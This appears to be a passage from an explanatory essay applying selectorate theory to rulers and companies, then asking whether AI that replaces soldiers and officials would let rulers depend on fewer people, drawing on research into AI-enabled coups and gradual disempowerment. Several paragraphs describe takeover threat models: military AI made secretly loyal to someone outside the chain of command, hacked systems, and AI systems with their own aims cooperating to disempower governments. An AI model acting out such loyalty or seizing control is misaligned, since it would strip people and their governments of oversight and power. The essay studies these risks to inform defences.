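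Even where a larger coalition improves a company, the benefits in this model go to shareholders. Employees without shares are like disenfranchised people in a state. They may gain if the company prospers, but a chief executive can also raise the share price by dismissing them.

### Where competence counts

In *The Dictator's Handbook and the politics of technical competence*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke compares the theory with his own experience of large technology companies. He writes that a senior manager typically relies on a small group of trusted engineers and managers, which looks much like a winning coalition. The theory predicts that these insiders will try to keep out anyone who could replace them, but in his experience they want more capable colleagues. This is mainly because a project succeeds or fails as a whole, so even a self-interested engineer does better on a strong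 team. Managers also distrust engineers who make themselves irreplaceable, and work to undermine them. Being the only person who can do a job is also lonely, and makes it hard to take leave.

Goedecke thinks the book barely discusses competence, and suspects that governments need it too. The worked example supports this suspicion. If a capable official raised the leader's revenue from 1,000 to 1,100, the challenger could offer each supporter another 0.1. A leader with ten supporters would have to pay only 1 more to match that, so she would keep 99 of the extra 100. In the simple model, even a dictator therefore has a strong reason to want competent people.

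A ruler has to weigh what an able lieutenant can achieve against the danger that he might use the reputation it earns him to become a rival. Of the 21 ministers whom Fidel Castro appointed in January 1959, 12 had resigned or lost their posts by the end of the year, and he removed four more in 1960. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that he later forced out Che Guevara partly because Guevara was so popular. A director at a software company has less to fear from a talented engineer, who usually can't take her job without her superiors' approval.

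Goedecke suggests a way to reconcile his experience with the theory. A chief executive has to satisfy a board, and can reward its members in various ways. A vice-president has to satisfy only her boss, and the main thing she can offer is success in what the boss wants done. Coalition politics would then matter most at the top, and competence would matter most in the middle. He calls this a guess. He also passes on a reader's suggestion that companies need competence more than governments do, because customers can change products more easily than citizens can change countries.

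The guess conflicts with Mowshowitz's account, in which competence stops mattering in middle management. The difference may lie in how easily superiors can see who did good work. They can tell whether a software project runs and which team built it. Where results take years to appear and many departments share the credit, a manager has more to gain from politics. Neither writer has tested this explanation.

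### Why not reward just 51 per cent?

In the comments on the post, Demski asked why elected leaders don't promise everything to 51 per cent of voters at the expense of the other 49. Leaders often need even fewer votes than that. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith calculate that about a fifth of the vote could be enough to control both the American presidency and Congress, if those votes were in the right places. In a two-party British election, a prime minister can win with a little over a quarter of the vote, by taking just over half the votes in just over half the constituencies. A commenter on *Building Blocks of Politics*, a LessWrong summary of the theory, notes that British parties can win large majorities with 35 per cent of the vote.

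Leaders do favour their own voters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point to local spending projects, fights over the tax code and electoral districts drawn to suit the party in power. That leaves the question of why leaders don't favour their own voters much more.

According to the theory, public goods are the cheaper way to please millions of supporters. As in the earlier example of club goods, this protects the other 49 per cent only when the leader can't easily exclude them. A secret ballot makes exclusion harder because she can't pay individuals for votes she never sees, though she can still target districts or occupations. Readers of the post suggested that laws and independent officials also limit exclusion by keeping many benefits open to everyone, such as the right to bid for government contracts. They also suggested that some voters care about fairness enough to vote against a policy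 that would enrich them.

The first of these limits raises a further problem for the theory, because leaders would like to remove such laws and officials. If they succeed, the coalition they need may shrink. So the size of the coalition depends partly on institutions that the model takes as given.

### Why oligarchies last

Another reader of Demski's post was puzzled that oligarchy, or rule by a small group, is common, and that both monarchies and democracies often seem to decay into it. Members of a small coalition want to keep it small, and members of a large one want it to grow, so a medium-sized coalition should tend to become either small or large.

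Demski conceded that the argument for two stable extremes is "a bit fuzzy", but defended it by arguing that democracies replace their leaders often and by a settled procedure, while dictatorships seldom replace them. In systems between the two, rivals have a good chance of taking power but no agreed way to do it, so each struggle may change the system.

Distinguishing W from S resolves much of the puzzle. Both are usually small in an oligarchy, as in a monarchy or a junta, so an oligarchy isn't in the middle. Saudi Arabia has a tiny selectorate, consisting of the royal family and a few important merchants and religious leaders, and an even smaller winning coalition. This suits the insiders, but the ruler would gain by widening the selectorate, as Louis XIV did. On this view, an oligarchy lasts as long as its members can stop the ruler from bringing in newcomers. They have to act together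 to do that, and each may be tempted to make a private deal with the ruler instead.

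## Would rulers need fewer people once AI can do the work?

In selectorate theory, even a brutal ruler has to keep some people loyal. Leopold II could ignore the Congolese, but he needed the loyalty of the officers who ran his police force. Several researchers now argue that AI could free rulers from this need, because machines would do the work that rulers have always needed people to do.

### The argument from replacement

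Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues most directly that AI could let rulers depend on fewer people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, some of whom may refuse to carry out illegal or unethical orders. AI systems that surpass human experts, together with robots, could replace all these people, and developers could train the systems to obey one person. Someone trying to seize power would then need few human supporters, or none. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

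In April 2025, the three researchers stressed that this would take AI far more capable than the systems of the time. It would also take cheap robots. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with large-scale production.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process in which nobody has to plan a coup. It argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them for labour, taxes and military service. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had to invest in education while still autocracies, which helped make them democracies two generations later. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to make such investments. Elections might continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring voters. Countries that kept relying on people would risk falling behind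 those that didn't, the kind of competition Alexander calls Moloch.

The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, starts from the premise that capital and labour depend on each other. If AI and robots ended this dependence, he argues, elites would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He presents this as unlikely but catastrophic.

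History gives the argument some support. Reviewing research on the rise of democracy in *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed mass armies. Industry's need for educated workers also increased workers' bargaining power. If machines did the fighting and the work, elites might come to see democracy as a burden with no benefit to them.

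Like selectorate theory, these arguments explain rulers' behavior in terms of the people rulers need. But Forethought, Kulveit and colleagues, and von Knebel list none of Bueno de Mesquita's work in their references. They draw instead on research into coups, state-building and democratization, and the people they think rulers need are often not the ones counted in selectorate theory.

### Removing a ruler and working for her

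A ruler may need people's work without needing their support. A miner whose taxes pay for the palace isn't in the winning coalition if the ruler can stay in power without his support. A pensioner is in it if the government needs her vote, even if she no longer works. AI can do the miner's job, but the government would still need the pensioner's vote.

A general belongs to a dictator's coalition because he supplies force. If obedient machines could supply it instead, the dictator might need neither the general's work nor his loyalty. AI therefore threatens to shrink the winning coalition (W) most directly where a ruler depends on armed supporters.

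Voters in a democracy rely on soldiers and officials to protect their power, even though that power doesn't come from the voters' own jobs. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs those soldiers and officials to go along with it. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines that obeyed the president took over those jobs, W could fall from millions to a handful without any change in election law. Rozenshtein (2025) similarly argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations still constrained earlier American presidents as their powers grew, and that AI eliminates those constraints.

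The simple model takes the government's revenue as given, so it has to be extended to cover a ruler who stops needing workers. Suppose the public good is schooling, which costs 100 but makes people productive enough to bring in another 120 in revenue. Even a leader with ten supporters would then provide it, because it brings in more than it costs. If AI took over the work and the extra revenue disappeared, she would stop providing it. A leader with 500 supporters would provide it in both cases, because her supporters benefit from it.

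On this reasoning, people who lose their economic value suffer most if they have no political power. Carvalho's claim about basic income is plausible when a ruler depends on a small coalition, but voters who can remove a government can demand an income from it even if they have no jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would keep this power. A government that lives on taxes depends on its citizens. If citizens came to depend on government payments instead, the government could take away their rights more easily. This argument is about how W might change over time, which the basic model cannot test because it treats W as fixed.

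### Evidence from oil and aid

Some governments already get much of their money without much work from their citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied such governments in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2009) and *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010). They extended selectorate theory to include revolutions, in which people overthrow the leader by acting outside the political system.

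A leader who fears a revolution can try to satisfy people by providing more public goods, or she can restrict the ones that help them organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. These restrictions also make people less productive, which matters to a leader who relies on their taxes but much less to one who relies on oil or foreign aid.

The 2009 results fit this account. Under revolutionary pressure, governments with income from natural resources or aid tended to reduce public goods and become more authoritarian, while those without it tended to provide more public goods and become more democratic. These results are the closest thing to a test of the AI argument because they include governments whose revenue doesn't depend on their people's work.

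Oil may also protect autocracy because it is hard for owners to move abroad. Von Knebel reports an explanation that rich people fear democracy less when they can move their wealth to another country, because voters then can't tax them as heavily. Oil wells can't be moved, so their owners have more to lose from democracy. If so, whether AI would have the same effect depends partly on how easily its owners could move it. Researchers disagree about whether data and computing power resemble oil.

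The comparison with oil could understate the effect of AI. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to guard the wells and arrest her opponents, whereas AI might do those jobs too. But the comparison could also overstate the effect, because many rulers would have to get their AI from foreign companies, which could stop supplying it. Easy revenue also need not destroy a large coalition that already exists. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

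Not all oil-rich autocracies neglect their people. Von Knebel notes that the Gulf states provide basic services to consolidate their power, and suggests that autocracies that do this could be the most stable, since they would also have popular support.

### The worked example with AI

The earlier worked example, whose numbers are invented, shows how AI might affect public goods. The leader had revenue of 1,000 and a selectorate of 1,000, and she provided the public good only if W was larger than the good's cost of 100. If AI cut the number of supporters she needed from 500 to 10, she would stop providing it.

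But AI might also make the public good cheaper, for example by automating much of the work of teachers and doctors. Suppose that the cost falls from 100 to 5. The challenger can now offer each supporter

(1,000 − 5)/1,000 + 1 = 1.995

A leader with ten supporters could match this with private payments of 19.95 in total. If she buys the public good, she owes each supporter only another 0.995, so she spends 5 + 9.95 = 14.95. This is cheaper, so she provides the public good again, although she needs no more people than before.

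With a single supporter, she doesn't. Paying him privately costs 1.995, while the public good and a smaller payment would cost 5.995.

| Coalition (W) | Cost of the public good | Does she provide it? | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | Yes | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | No | 981 |
| 10 | 5 | Yes | 985.05 |
| 1 | 5 | No | 998.005 |
| 0 | 5 | Depends on what she wants | 1,000, or 995 if she provides it |

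When W is 0, a challenger has no supporters to win over, so the leader has no offer to match. The model then makes no prediction about public goods. She could provide this one for half a per cent of her revenue, but whether she did would depend only on her own wishes.

Greater wealth alone doesn't change the result. If AI raised revenue to 10,000 while the public good still cost 100, a leader with ten supporters would still not provide it. The leader would pay the supporters 109 in total and keep the other 9,891.

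Lower costs would also help with some public goods more than others. AI might make medical advice very cheap, but a free press hurts a dictator mainly because it helps her opponents, and AI wouldn't necessarily change that.

### Would supporters let her replace them?

If a general hands his army's work to robots, the ruler may no longer have a reason to pay him. The people a would-be dictator asks for help have a similar worry, because she could replace them with AI once she had won. If they expect W, the size of the winning coalition, to fall to zero, they can expect no place in the new coalition and have little reason to help unless she pays them in advance.

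But a ruler already in power could replace her supporters one at a time. Members of a small coalition gain when it shrinks, as long as they keep their places, so if robots replaced one of ten generals, the other nine might welcome the change. To protect themselves, they would have to act together while the ruler still needed them. This would be easier for elites with power of their own, like those Weeks describes.

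Generals might also find it hard to object to automation. Forethought expects military competition to pressure countries to automate quickly. In a crisis, a general who opposed automation could appear to be putting his job before his country's safety.

### The people who build the machines

A ruler who replaces her soldiers with AI comes to depend on whoever builds and maintains it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that every country's military would eventually rely completely on AI for protection against other countries' AI, and that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. Forethought warns that developers could make military systems secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, and that hackers could take control of them. These risks could make an autocrat less secure, since she would have no human soldiers to defend her if she lost control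 of the AI.

The builders might then become the new winning coalition, and an expensive one. Suppose that the ruler needs ten engineers and only twenty people can do the work. A challenger could offer 1,000/10 = 100 to each engineer he chose, but each would have only a one-in-two chance of being chosen. To keep her ten, the ruler would therefore have to pay each of them 50, or half her revenue in total. She would keep less for herself, but she still wouldn't provide a public good that cost 100, because ten supporters are too few to make it worthwhile.

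Forethought argues that once AI can do AI research, companies could replace their human researchers, which might leave only a few senior leaders with access to the most capable systems.

Cotra also considers AI systems that develop aims of their own. If this happened to the systems running the American and Chinese militaries, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the systems' aims differed. Rulers who had replaced human soldiers with AI would then be at the mercy of those systems. Kulveit and colleagues similarly qualify the appeal of AI officials, who wouldn't form independent power bases or challenge authority "if successfully controlled".

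### Better-informed dictators and stronger citizens

Dictators have often struggled to find out what is happening in their own countries. Von Knebel thinks AI could remove much of this disadvantage. Soviet planners couldn't process enough information to run an economy from the centre, but AI might be able to. A government with no concern for privacy could also gather everyone's data in one place.

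Processing more information doesn't make it more accurate. People who fear the police hide their opinions, and officials who fear their superiors falsify their figures. An AI system trained on those records could repeat the errors, and a ruler with fewer human officials would have fewer people to warn her about them. Surveillance would help if it recorded what people did as well as what they said, but it might not reveal what they would do if the regime weakened.

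AI could also help citizens. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities, because different groups could keep one another in check. But it doubts that access would be so equal. It expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and it expects those developers to keep their most dangerous systems secret. It therefore wants companies to share powerful AI with many independent groups, including legislators, auditors and journalists. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests in institutions that have become too fast or complicated for them to follow.

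Autonomous weapons might also spread to people outside governments, which could give rulers a new reason to fear a revolt. But guns are a discouraging precedent, since von Knebel finds little correlation across countries between gun ownership and democracy. Terrorists would also have access to these weapons.

### Machines that refuse

If human disobedience protects people from tyrants, developers could try to build some of it into AI. Anthropic adopted this idea in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The company writes that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed "many human hands", including soldiers, officials and employees. It worries that replacing those people with AI could remove an important check, and it wants Claude to provide a similar check by refusing to help with such power grabs, even when the request comes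 from Anthropic.

Forethought also proposes keeping more people involved. Large groups of autonomous weapons could act only with the approval of several people, and governments could buy military AI from several independent suppliers. In selectorate theory's terms, such rules would increase W, because a ruler would need more people's cooperation to use force.

AI may refuse orders less reliably than people do. Soldiers decide separately, so a ruler who persuades one of them hasn't persuaded the rest. The same bad argument could work on every copy of an AI model, and a developer could retrain all the copies at once. Training AI to follow the law wouldn't settle every case, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. Forethought rejects making AI systems defer completely to a committee, since the committee could then seize power itself.

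The three researchers concede that a leader might also remove these safeguards on her way to power, but argue that she couldn't remove all of them alone. Their examples of safeguards include government oversight and technical limits that developers place on use.

### An estimate of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 post in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future (nonplus, 2026). The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It therefore excludes Cotra's scenario of armies with their own aims. Allowing for either assumption to fail would lower the estimate.

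The author combined intuitive judgements with a simple model that also relies on them, and gave wide ranges. The number is best read as one informed person's opinion.

Heads of government account for most of the 23 per cent. In the likeliest scenario of all or the next likeliest, either an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or a democratic leader teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

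Even in a group of 25, the leader might still need supporters. If she needed 13 of them to stay in power, those 13 could demand a large share of the wealth and might restrain her in other ways. But they would be too few to give her a selfish reason to buy everyone else an expensive public good.
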